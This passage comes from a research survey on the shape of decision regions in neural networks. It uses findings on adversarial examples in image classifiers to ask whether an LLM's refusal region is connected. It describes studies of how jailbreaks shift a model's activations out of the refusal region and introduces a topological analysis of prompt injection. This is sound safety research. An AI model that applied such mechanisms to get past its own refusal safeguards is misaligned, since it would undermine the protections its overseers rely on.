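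The same experiments show that the regions are not convex. When Fawzi and colleagues blended two images with the same label in random proportions, the network kept the label about 80% of the time. When they blended five or more, it usually did not. One possible reason is that the network keeps the label only when a single image dominates the blend. The largest share is always at least half in a blend of two, but it can be as little as a fifth in a blend of five.

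If refusal has a flat boundary, any blend of refused activations also produces a refusal, no matter how many are blended. Blends of two are a weak test of this, because most of them can stay inside a region that is clearly not convex. Blends of five or ten would be a stricter test.

### Filling in loops

Swaminathan and Akgün extended the work from paths to loops. They took four images with the same label, joined them in a loop using Fawzi and colleagues' search, and tried to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving that label's region. In a simply connected region, this is possible for every loop.

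The program starts with a single four-sided patch, made by blending the four corner images, and checks the label at a grid of points on it. If any label is wrong, the program splits the patch into four smaller ones and nudges any new corner with the wrong label back into the region. It repeats this until every patch either passes the check or has corners that differ by at most half a grey level (out of 256) per pixel on average. If any patch is still failing and above that size after 14 rounds of splitting, the loop counts as unresolved.

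The program filled all 6,000 loops that Swaminathan and Akgün tried on ImageNet, one for each of the 1,000 labels in each of six networks. The first patch passed without splitting for only 41.5% of loops in the easiest network and 6.5% in the hardest, where the average surface needed about 24,000 patches. But no loop needed more than 10 of the 14 rounds.

The edges of these surfaces are more informative about connectedness than their interiors. Each loop consists of four paths between images, so the study also produced 24,000 successful path searches. Two of the six networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, are transformers, and all six are newer than CaffeNet, so the earlier finding is not peculiar to one old network. However, the sample within each label is small, with only four photographs per label and network. Swaminathan and Akgün took the first four that the network assigned to the label rather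 than drawing them at random. They also used only ordinary photographs as corners, so they did not test adversarial pairs as the earlier study did.

They then compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. The program filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in two networks with random weights, so it does not succeed automatically. About 82% of the sampled points on the first patch already had the right label in the trained networks, compared with about 7% in the random ones.

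The comparison with random networks is weaker evidence about what training does, because the random networks had to be adjusted first. Before the adjustment, one of them gave all 10,000 test images the same label. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore subtracted each label's average score before picking the highest, which changes the regions. An unresolved loop might also have a filling that the program failed to find.

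In a separate control, Swaminathan and Akgün tested how small a hole the program can detect. They defined an artificial region with a known hole, a ring in two coordinates extended without limit in the other 3,070. A loop around the hole should have no filling, and the program left it unresolved when the hole's radius was 12 grey levels and for smaller holes down to half a grey level, the size at which it stops checking the inside of patches. At a quarter of a grey level or less, the program missed the hole and accepted the filling.

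Trained regions may contain gaps of that size too. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two finished surfaces more densely, 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label, and the other six all lay inside tiny patches. Results were also slightly worse at other patch-size settings, where the program could not bring some point back into the region in 13 of 588 attempts. The study is good evidence that loops between ordinary photographs can shrink to a point at a resolution of about half a grey level, but testing loops cannot detect pockets.

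### Fragments in flat slices

Other studies seem to contradict the finding that regions are connected. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues took three images at a time and coloured each point on the plane through them by the label the network gave it. For some networks, the plane broke up into many small patches of colour.

How fragmented the regions were depended on the network's size and the quality of its training labels. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at widths from 1 to the usual 64, with 20% of the training labels wrong. At width 4, the network was too small to fit the training data, and in the plane they show, it labelled only one of the three images correctly. At width 10, it could fit nearly all the training data, including most of the wrong labels, and its regions became chaotic. By width 20, the patches had begun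 to merge and the borders were smooth. When all the labels were correct, the borders changed little beyond width 4.

This may happen because, to fit a cat photograph mislabeled as a truck, the network has to extend its "truck" region to a point among the cats. A network barely large enough to do this may also have to distort the surrounding area.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, trained small image classifiers of varying width. They sampled 500 sets of three training images from the same class and tested 2,500 evenly spaced points on the plane through each set, counting each group of neighbouring points with the same label as one fragment. The average number of fragments rose and fell with the network's error rate on new images and peaked in networks just large enough to fit their training data.

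They then repeated the count inside the network. For each hidden layer, they drew the plane through the three images' activations at that layer and ran each point through the remaining layers to get its label. Fragments appeared there too, but their number fell steadily with depth through the last hidden layer they tested. This agrees with the proof that each label's region is convex at the final layer, so a plane can meet it in at most one piece. Most experiments on refusal use middle or late layers, so if language models behave similarly, slices there should be less fragmented than slices through the input.

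A region that looks fragmented in a plane can still be connected, because a path can leave the plane. Suppose a network with three inputs assigns a label whenever $s(x,y) + z > 0$, for some function $s$. In the plane $z = 0$, the region is wherever $s$ is positive, which could be a dozen separate pieces. The third dimension connects them, however many there are, because a path can start in one piece, increase $z$ until the label holds all the way across to another, cross over, and come back down. The networks in these two studies take images with 3,072 coordinates, so each plane leaves out 3,070 dimensions.

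Fawzi and colleagues give an example of this. The straight line between two of their images passes through four other regions before it returns to the original label, but they found a bent path between the images that never leaves the original region. Checking only the straight line would wrongly suggest that the region is in two separate pieces.

The fragment counts also depend on the grid. A grid of 2,500 points has about 50 along each side, so it can miss a narrow connection between two patches or a small isolated patch. A plane can also make a disconnected region look connected if it crosses only one of the region's pieces.

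Slices are much better evidence about convexity. A convex region meets a plane in a single piece, so if a label appears on one plane in two patches that are really separate, its region cannot be convex. The fragment counts are therefore consistent with the blending results of Fawzi and colleagues. Of the four candidate shapes for refusal, a connected region with a folded boundary best matches image classifiers. One reservation is that the worst fragmentation occurred in networks that could barely fit data with many wrong labels, while the successful path searches used standard trained networks. A path search in the fragmented networks would be a harder test of connectedness.

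The same caution may apply to refusal. If a model's training data contains a refusal for one request and an answer for a nearly identical one, the model has to fit a border between them. Image networks' decision regions fragmented most when the training labels were inconsistent in this way. But the effect faded in wider networks, and these experiments don't show whether it would occur in a chat model trained to refuse.

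Two-dimensional pictures can also mislead when they compress a space instead of slicing it. Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, plotted the last-layer activations of cat and dog images along the two directions in which they vary most. A complicated border appeared late in training and then vanished, leaving one that was almost straight. But only a linear step follows the last layer, so the border in the full space is flat throughout training. To colour each point in the plot, Yao averaged the full activations of nearby training images and applied the linear step to that average. The complicated border therefore reflects how cats and dogs overlapped in the plot, not the shape of the actual decision boundary.

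### Convexity in hidden layers

The studies so far mostly follow paths through pixel space, but refusal depends on internal activations. Tětková and colleagues examined regions of activation space in networks for text, images, sound, movement and medical images. Their interest came from cognitive science, where the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had proposed that people arrange things in mental spaces in which distance represents dissimilarity, and that natural concepts, such as the colour red, occupy convex regions of these spaces.

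Convexity would make concepts easier to learn. Someone who knows that two shades are red could infer that every shade between them is red, so a few examples would cover a large area. Convex regions also arise if people classify each object by its nearest prototype, or typical example.

Tětková and colleagues measured convexity in two ways. For the Euclidean score, they tested ten points on the segment between two activations of the same class. The score is the share of those points that stay in the class, averaged over many pairs.

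The graph score uses only activations of real inputs, each linked to its ten nearest neighbours. For two activations of the same class, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route along the links. The pair's score is the share of intermediate activations on that route that belong to the same class. It is 1 if a single link joins the pair, and 0 if no route exists. With random labels, the average score would be roughly one divided by the number of classes, or about 5% for 20 classes.

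The text experiment used the network closest to a chat model, RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing text. The data were about 18,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics. Tětková and colleagues first froze the network and trained a linear layer on top to predict the topic. The graph score stayed roughly constant across layers, while the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same task then increased both the separation between topics and the convexity of their regions.

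Even after fine-tuning, the graph score did not reach 100% in the last layer. Posts on some closely related topics lie next to each other, so the shortest path between two posts on one topic can pass through a post on another.

The other kinds of data showed a similar pattern. Both scores were far above the level for random labels, and fine-tuning generally raised them. In the network for movement data, which sorts wrist-sensor recordings into four activity levels, the Euclidean score before fine-tuning rose from about 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last. In a network for pictures of blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. The proof about the last layer guarantees the final Euclidean score of 100%, so the informative scores are those from earlier layers, where no theorem applies.

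A region can have a high Euclidean score without being connected. Suppose a class has two equal convex pieces with a narrow gap between them. Half of all random pairs have both activations in the same piece and score 100%. The other half cross the gap, and if two of the ten points on each segment fall in it, they score 80%. The average is 90%, which suggests an almost convex region, although no path joins the pieces. One could test for connectedness by linking every pair of activations whose segment stays in the class from end to end, then checking whether chains of these links join all the activations. This test could miss gaps narrower than the spacing between the ten points.

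The graph score has the opposite weakness, since it can suggest breaks where none exist. Tětková and colleagues proved that the decision regions in the last layer of the movement network are convex, so each must be in one piece. Graph scores in that layer still stayed below 100%, which the researchers suggested might be due to disconnected subregions. In a convex region, however, the graph can detect only separate clusters of data, with no recordings in between. A map of refused prompts could likewise show separate clusters for weapons and fraud even if the model would refuse at every point between them.

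The study later appeared in *Nature Communications*. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a notice from the researchers' university, Jensen (2025) quotes the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, who called convexity "surprisingly common in deep networks" and possibly a fundamental property that emerges as machines learn. According to the notice, the more convex the regions are after pretraining, the better a model learns a specialist task. The 2023 preprint did find this relationship, but it was weak. The correlation between a class's convexity before fine-tuning and the network's accuracy on it afterwards was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, so convexity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. In a follow-up paper, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity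 in image transformers also correlates with how well the networks match human behaviour.

The effect of fine-tuning is the most relevant finding here because chat models also learn to refuse through fine-tuning. If safety training acts as topic training did in RoBERTa, it should make the refusal region more convex. The analogy is loose, though. RoBERTa learned to choose one of 20 topics through a linear layer built for that task, with many examples of each topic. A chat model learns to write refusals as ordinary text, using the same output layer it uses for everything else.

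### From image labels to refusal

The path experiments suggest that trained networks tend to form connected regions even though their architecture allows disconnected ones. This makes it somewhat more likely that a chat model's refusal region is connected. The experiments provide weaker evidence about pockets, which are pieces of the compliance region.

An image study looks at one label at a time, whereas the compliance region contains every kind of answer a model can give, so it resembles the region "anything except puma". Such a region can be disconnected even when every single label has a connected region. Suppose "puma" fills a ring in the plane, "lion" fills the disc inside it and "dog" fills everything outside. Each label's region is connected, so a path search on any one label would succeed every time. But the region "anything except puma" has two pieces, because the ring separates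 the lions from the dogs.

A chat model could have such a pocket if the answers inside it were of a kind the model never gave elsewhere. If jailbroken and ordinary answers instead shared a label, such as the same opening token, and that label's region were connected, the jailbroken activations could not be in a pocket. The adversarial pairs of Fawzi and colleagues resemble this second case more closely, since the altered photographs received the same label as the ordinary ones. The direct test would be to search for a path between a jailbroken activation and an ordinary benign one, accepting any coherent answer along the way.

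This test is harder to apply to a language model because the model's output can be incoherent. An image classifier assigns every input a label, so every point on a path belongs to some class. A language model may produce nonsense partway along, in which case the path has left the compliance region without entering the refusal region. Each check also takes more work. An image needs one pass through the network, while a point in activation space needs a written reply and a judgement of whether that reply is a refusal, an answer or neither. The judgement has to be reliable, because a single error can make a path appear to leave the region when it doesn't, or hide the point where it does.

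Tracing paths is also harder in a language model because the refusal region at one position depends on the rest of the prompt. An image is one complete point, so both ends of a path lie in the same space and the same region. Suppose a language model refuses one prompt about weapons and another about fraud. If an experimenter moves the last activation of the weapons prompt towards that of the fraud prompt and leaves the other positions unchanged, later layers still receive information from the weapons request. The model might not refuse at the far end of the path, even though it refused the fraud prompt itself. Moving all positions together avoids this problem, but it requires prompts with the same number of tokens or a rule for matching their positions.

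## Whether adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets

The idea that adversarial examples sit in small isolated pockets dates from their discovery in image classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues found paths from adversarial images to ordinary ones, which is evidence against this idea. But most of the dispute has been about how close the boundary between two labels comes to real images, and why.

### Pockets or broad regions

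Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. In small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about 16 times as strong still left accuracy at 51%. They inferred that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every number even though a number picked at random is almost surely irrational.

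That comparison can't be literally true of a neural network. The scores change continuously with the image, so if the correct label scores higher than every other label on an image, it also does so throughout some small ball around that image. Any pockets must therefore have some width and some space between them. Adversarial examples could also be rare without being isolated. For instance, they could form a single connected sheet across pixel space, so thin that random sampling would usually miss it.

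A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples do not sit in isolated pockets. It started with a classifier whose score is $w \cdot x$. If an attacker changes each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large one. Any other change that lines up well enough with $w$ also works, so the adversarial examples fill a broad region.

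Deep networks consist largely of linear parts, so Goodfellow and colleagues expected an attack that works on linear models to work on them too. A single step that changed each pixel by 0.25, following the sign of the gradient, made a deep network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST test digits. They also moved a digit different distances along such a direction and found that the wrong labels persisted over wide stretches, "not in fine pockets". This rules out very small pockets along that line, but not large ones.

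Critics disputed the linear explanation more than the claim that adversarial regions are broad. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that $w \cdot x$ grows with the number of pixels too, so the effect of the change need not grow relative to it. When they enlarged digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked equally strong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output changes slope more often along adversarial directions than along random ones, contrary to what the linear explanation assumes. But the slope can change many times without the label changing, so this result is compatible with broad regions of error.

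### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how broad these regions are by counting perpendicular directions that all lead to an error. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, and suppose a change of fixed length fools the network if the cosine of its angle with $g$ is at least $\alpha$. The squared cosines between $g$ and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the largest possible number of such directions is

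$$k = \min\{\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\, d\}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues constructed these directions for MNIST digits and tested them on the network they came from and on a second one. They also tested random changes from the space that the directions span.

| Type of network | Directions that fooled the first network | Directions that also fooled the second | Random changes that fooled the first | Random changes that fooled the second |
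|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The direction counts are averages, and they measure how wide a patch of errors is when seen from the original image. They are often described as the dimension of the "adversarial subspace", but any patch with some volume has all 784 dimensions of the digit images. About $(L/\delta)^2$ perpendicular changes of length $L$ can cross a flat boundary at distance $\delta$ from the image. The changes for the fully connected networks had length 5, so one flat boundary 0.75 away would be enough to give 44 directions.

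The random mixtures of the 44 directions are better evidence against scattered pockets, because 99% of them fooled the network. If each direction led to its own small pocket, most mixtures would land between the pockets and fail to fool it. The successful mixtures could still all lie in one large pocket.

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which is called transfer. In the 2013 experiments with two small networks trained to recognize digits, examples made for one network fooled the other 6.6% of the time in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while stronger random noise fooled neither. If the pockets were accidents of a particular training run, a second network would have them in different places, and transfer would be rare.

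Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks' decision boundaries lie close together. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and another's was only about 0.32 from the first. A change that slightly overshoots the first boundary will usually cross the second too. Transfer is not inevitable, since they also built a version of MNIST on which examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier. Transfer also does not rule out isolated pockets, because networks trained on similar data could learn the same ones. For the same reason, jailbreaks that transfer between language models do not rule out pockets in those models.

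### A boundary tilted against the data

Tanay and Griffin also objected that nobody had explained why training would create pockets. Their alternative explanation relies on real images filling only a thin part of pixel space. The boundary must separate the classes within that part but can run at almost any angle outside it.

Suppose every image has two coordinates and the second is always zero. One class sits at $(1,0)$ and the other at $(-1,0)$. The boundary $x + ty = 0$ classifies both correctly for every value of $t$. When $t = 0$, the boundary is 1 away from each class, but when $t = 10$, it is only about 0.1 away. A small change to the second coordinate, which never varies in the data, can then change the label. Each class's region is a half-plane, so adversarial examples can exist without isolated pockets.

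The argument still works if the second coordinate varies slightly. In Tanay and Griffin's example, it varies a thousandth as much as the first. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the data but brings it about six times closer to a typical image.

However, their mathematics covers only flat boundaries. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the strongest adversarial examples came from overfitting. Stronger regularization, which limits how closely a classifier fits individual training examples, reduced them. The theory therefore doesn't explain why well-regularized deep networks have boundaries so close to their data.

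### Dimples around the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a version for curved boundaries in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In their example, the images lie on a flat horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, in red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard. The trained network's boundary ran close along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between them. They describe two phases of training, in which the boundary first clings to the sheet and then develops shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side.

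In this picture, moving a red image a short distance down takes it into a large region that the network labels blue. The red clusters are separate patches on the sheet, but they connect through the space above it. If the refusal region has this shape, different kinds of refused request may be connected only through activations that no prompt produces.

To test the idea on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. Attacks restricted to the sheet needed changes 3.6 to 6.2 times as large as unrestricted attacks did, while attacks perpendicular to it needed changes only 1% to 3% larger. The part of an unrestricted change that lay along the sheet contributed only 2% to 8% of that change's effect on the scores.

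The angles themselves are weaker evidence, because in thousands of dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a thin sheet. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a random change would be 4.9 times as long as its projection onto the sheet, while the adversarial changes were 5.6 times as long as theirs. On MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial changes were less perpendicular than random ones.

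A more serious objection is that adversarial examples may also lie on the sheet. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that attacks along an approximation of the sheet succeeded more often than attacks away from it. This does not directly contradict Shamir and colleagues, who measured how far an attack had to go, and the two studies approximated the sheet differently. Because nobody has an exact description of the set of natural photographs, *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) proposes tests on artificial images, for which a program can compute both the set and the correct labels.

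### Small error rates in high dimensions

Spheres are another case where the exact set is available. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet an attack that could move points only along their own sphere found errors about 0.18 away from typical points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

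Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with even a small error rate on the inner sphere must have this problem. If its accuracy is $p$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.1. This is because most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any equator, so a cap that covers even 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

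A single cap keeps errors furthest away on average, while scattering the same total area in pockets brings them closer. Gilmer and colleagues found that trained networks' errors were nearly as far away as this limit allows, which would be surprising if the errors were widely scattered.

They also trained a simpler network whose boundary is exactly an ellipsoid. The region inside is convex, and the region outside is connected. After training on a million points, the ellipsoid was too long or too short along more than 300 of its 500 axes. The network had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was at most one in 100 billion. Adversarial examples therefore don't imply that either region is broken up or even has a complicated border.

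The main objection to the argument is that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from a typical digit. A trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so the theorem doesn't explain why errors are so close in that case. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the geometric argument to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, but it assumes that each label keeps at least a fixed share of pixel space as the number of pixels grows.

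Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, brought the argument closer to real images by adding noise to them. If the errors around an image fill a half-space, and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel causes an error with probability $\mu$, then the nearest error is at distance

$$\delta = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time and the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error to a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.23 away, while the noise itself moves the image about 5.54. Ford and colleagues found that, for most test images in several networks, the nearest errors found by attacks were close to the distance a flat boundary predicts.

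Ford and colleagues also drew planes through an original image, a misclassified noisy copy and an adversarial example. In one of these planes, the adversarial example was 0.159 from the image and the noisy images were about 2.22 away, yet both errors lay in the same connected patch. A patch that is connected within a plane is also connected in the full space, although patches that look separate in a plane may be joined outside it. This adversarial example was therefore at the near edge of a region that extends to at least about 14 times its distance from the image. Other slices in the paper show more complicated borders.

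Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the size of the region of image space that a network assigns to one class. They adjusted random-noise images until a network assigned each one to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for photographs of one class. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool.

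Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a region this large must pass close to any image. But their measure of dimension would give the same result for many small pockets scattered throughout the space, since samples from those would also vary in every direction. The path searches that started from altered noise images are better evidence that the region is connected.

### Where the boundary curves

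If small pockets surrounded an image, the nearest boundary would have to curve sharply in many directions to enclose them. Fawzi and colleagues measured this curvature for two CIFAR-10 networks, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. Let $F$ be the difference between the scores of the two labels that meet at a boundary point $z$, and let $H$ be the matrix of its second derivatives there. The curvature in a direction $v$ along the boundary is

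$$\kappa(z,v) = \frac{v^{\top} H v}{\|v\|^2\,\|\nabla F(z)\|}$$

A value of zero means the boundary is flat in that direction. Most values were close to zero, and only a few directions had substantial curvature.

These few directions were largely the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected them from 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved strongly along them near images they had not used. They then took the 200 most widely shared directions and measured how much of different changes lay within them:

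| Change to the image | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Each number is the length of the change's projection onto the 200 directions, divided by the length of the whole change. Noise within these directions also changed the network's labels far more often than noise outside them. So the networks are most vulnerable along the directions in which their boundaries curve most. A straight line between two images runs mostly along flat directions, which helps explain why the paths between images were nearly straight.

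In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature with a new method that they say corrects errors in earlier ones. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, then checked random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, but in some cases the boundary was much further away between two of the directions than along either. They had to leave out boundary points outside the range of valid pixel values, which in ordinary networks could be up to 60% of the sampled directions.

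The boundary again curved more in adversarial directions than in random ones. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy did. If the same is true of refusal, models with similar architectures could have quite different boundaries after different safety training.

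### Close boundaries and broken regions

Closeness to a boundary and fragmentation are different properties. The tilted line separates two unbroken regions, and every image is close to the boundary. A label's region could instead consist of two large balls far apart, with every image near the centre of one of them. The region would then be in two pieces, but no small change to an image could alter its label. Swaminathan and Akgün also distinguish local vulnerability from the overall shape of a region. If a small change to an activation turned a refusal into an answer, that would therefore show that the compliance region is nearby, but not that the change had reached a pocket.

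Of the four candidate shapes, connected regions with a folded boundary still fit the image evidence best. The folds are less fine than the comparison with interlocking combs suggests, at least near real images. The boundary there often looks almost flat, although blends of several images show that the regions are not convex overall. None of these studies found an isolated pocket, but their methods make small ones easy to miss. Attacks usually follow the gradient from an image towards an error, so they tend to find broad regions and could overlook a tiny pocket that has little effect on the scores around it.

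## Where harmful, refused and jailbroken prompts lie in activation space

The image studies searched for paths and boundaries between points. Researchers studying language models more often start by running a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, recording the activation each one produces, and describing how those activations are distributed. This shows which kinds of prompt lie near one another, but it doesn't show whether a region is connected, because that depends on how the model behaves between the recorded points.

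### Clouds of harmful and harmless prompts

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, studied six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families. They ran each model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the last token in every layer, and reduced these activations to fewer dimensions with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the directions in which they vary most. t-SNE and UMAP arrange the points so that close neighbours stay close, and may stretch the cloud of points or split it apart to do so.

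To measure how well the two groups separate in a picture with $D$ coordinates, Hildebrandt and colleagues rescale each coordinate to a standard deviation of one half and compute

$$\mathrm{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\frac{\bar d_{\text{harmful}} + \bar d_{\text{harmless}}}{2} - \bar d_{\text{between}}\right]$$

The first two terms are the average distances within each group, and the last is the average distance between a harmful point and a harmless one. A score of 0 means that the groups overlap completely, and $-1$ means that they form tight, distant clusters. These are the best scores for the larger model in each family:

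| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | −0.51 (layer 24) | −0.60 (layer 11) | −0.80 (layer 15) |
| Qwen2-1.5B (28 layers) | −0.44 (layer 4) | −0.71 (layer 2) | −0.89 (layer 18) |
| Bloom-3B (30 layers) | −0.40 (layer 6) | −0.63 (layer 28) | −0.66 (layer 25) |

t-SNE and UMAP beat PCA in all six models, and Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that refusal is nonlinear and doesn't come down to a single direction. The scores are weak evidence for this. Suppose that in a two-dimensional picture the horizontal coordinate is 1 for every harmful prompt and $-1$ for every harmless one, while the vertical coordinate is random noise with a normal distribution. A straight line separates the groups perfectly, yet the GDV is only about $-0.45$, because the noise spreads each group out. The PCA scores in the study ranged from $-0.40$ to $-0.51$, so a flat boundary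 might make no errors at all in these models. t-SNE and UMAP pull neighbours together, which can improve the score whether or not the boundary curves.

The study also reports that each model family handles refusal at a different depth, with Qwen separating the groups early and Llama gradually. This finding too depends partly on the dimensionality-reduction method. In Qwen2-1.5B, the layer with the best separation is 4 under PCA but 18 under UMAP, and in Bloom-3B it is 6 under PCA but 28 under t-SNE.

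Hildebrandt and colleagues labelled each prompt by the dataset it came from, not by whether the model refused it. Their maps are therefore better evidence about the harmful-content region than about the refusal region. The two datasets also differ in style, which can matter a good deal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a readout of harmfulness from activations fired at a rate of 0.97 on prompts phrased like AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, but at 0.49 on unsafe prompts with different phrasing.

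Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reduced differences in wording by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words. A straight line still separated the harmful and harmless questions in a PCA plot, so wording probably doesn't fully explain the separation.

### How jailbreaks shift activations

Ball and colleagues mainly studied how jailbreaks change activations. They began with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and kept the types that worked well on each of four models. For each request, they took the middle-layer activation with the jailbreak and subtracted the activation without it. A PCA plot of these differences showed one cluster for each type of jailbreak, even for a type whose added text is unreadable and changes from request to request.

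This plot shows how each jailbreak shifts a request's activation, and its clusters show that each type of jailbreak moves different requests in a similar way. They don't show that each type has its own piece of the compliance region, because the plot leaves out where the activations end up. If a jailbreak moves two distant activations by the same vector, their shifts coincide in the plot, but the activations remain as far apart as before.

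The shifts are also partly similar across jailbreak types. Ball and colleagues averaged the differences for each type into a "jailbreak vector" and found that most pairs of these vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. If each vector were the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its type, with all these parts at right angles to one another, a cosine of 0.5 would mean that the shared part accounts for half of the vector's squared length.

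This common part affects refusal. When Ball and colleagues subtracted the vector for one jailbreak type from the activations of prompts jailbroken by other types, most of the jailbreaks failed. In Qwen1.5 14B, each vector left at most 0.42% of them working on average, compared with 61% for a random vector of the same length. So a single shift moves most of these activations out of the region where the model gives a harmful answer. A single shift could also do this if the activations lay in an enclosed pocket or in a fold of the border.

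Jailbreaks may work by making the model represent harmful requests as harmless. Ball and colleagues used the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless questions as a harmfulness vector, then measured how closely activations at the end of the instruction aligned with it. Successful jailbreaks reduced this alignment in most models, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and least in MPT 7B.

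However, the size of the drop did not predict how often a jailbreak worked. One of the two jailbreak types that lowered alignment most worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B, while a type that lowered it little in Qwen1.5 14B worked on 97%. Ball and colleagues also note that the activation they measured may encode the decision to refuse as well as harmfulness. They repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all tokens and got similar results, though the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

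### Growing balls around the points

Persistent homology uses all the distances between activations, whereas PCA plots discard most of them. The method places a ball around each activation and grows all the balls at the same rate. When two balls touch, a link forms between their centres. Each point starts as its own component, and whenever a link joins two components, one of them "dies". Links can also close into a loop around an empty space, and the loop dies when the growing balls fill that space.

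A barcode records these births and deaths, with one bar for each component or loop. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) gives the usual rule for computing it, the Vietoris–Rips filtration. At scale $\varepsilon$, the filtration links every pair of points at most $\varepsilon$ apart and fills in a triangle as soon as all three of its sides are present.

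The points 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 on a line start as five separate components. Three disappear at scale 1, when neighbouring points link up, and another disappears at scale 3, when the two groups merge. The last one remains at every larger scale. The bar that ends at 3 measures the gap between the groups. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 form a loop when neighbours link up at scale 0.52, and triangles fill it at scale 1.73. Loops that arise by accident in scattered points usually have much shorter bars.

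Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this method to six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their main data came from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document the model retrieves for a user. For each layer they studied, they drew 64 samples from clean inputs and 64 from inputs with an injection. Each sample contained 4,096 activations, all taken at the last token, and they computed a barcode for each sample.

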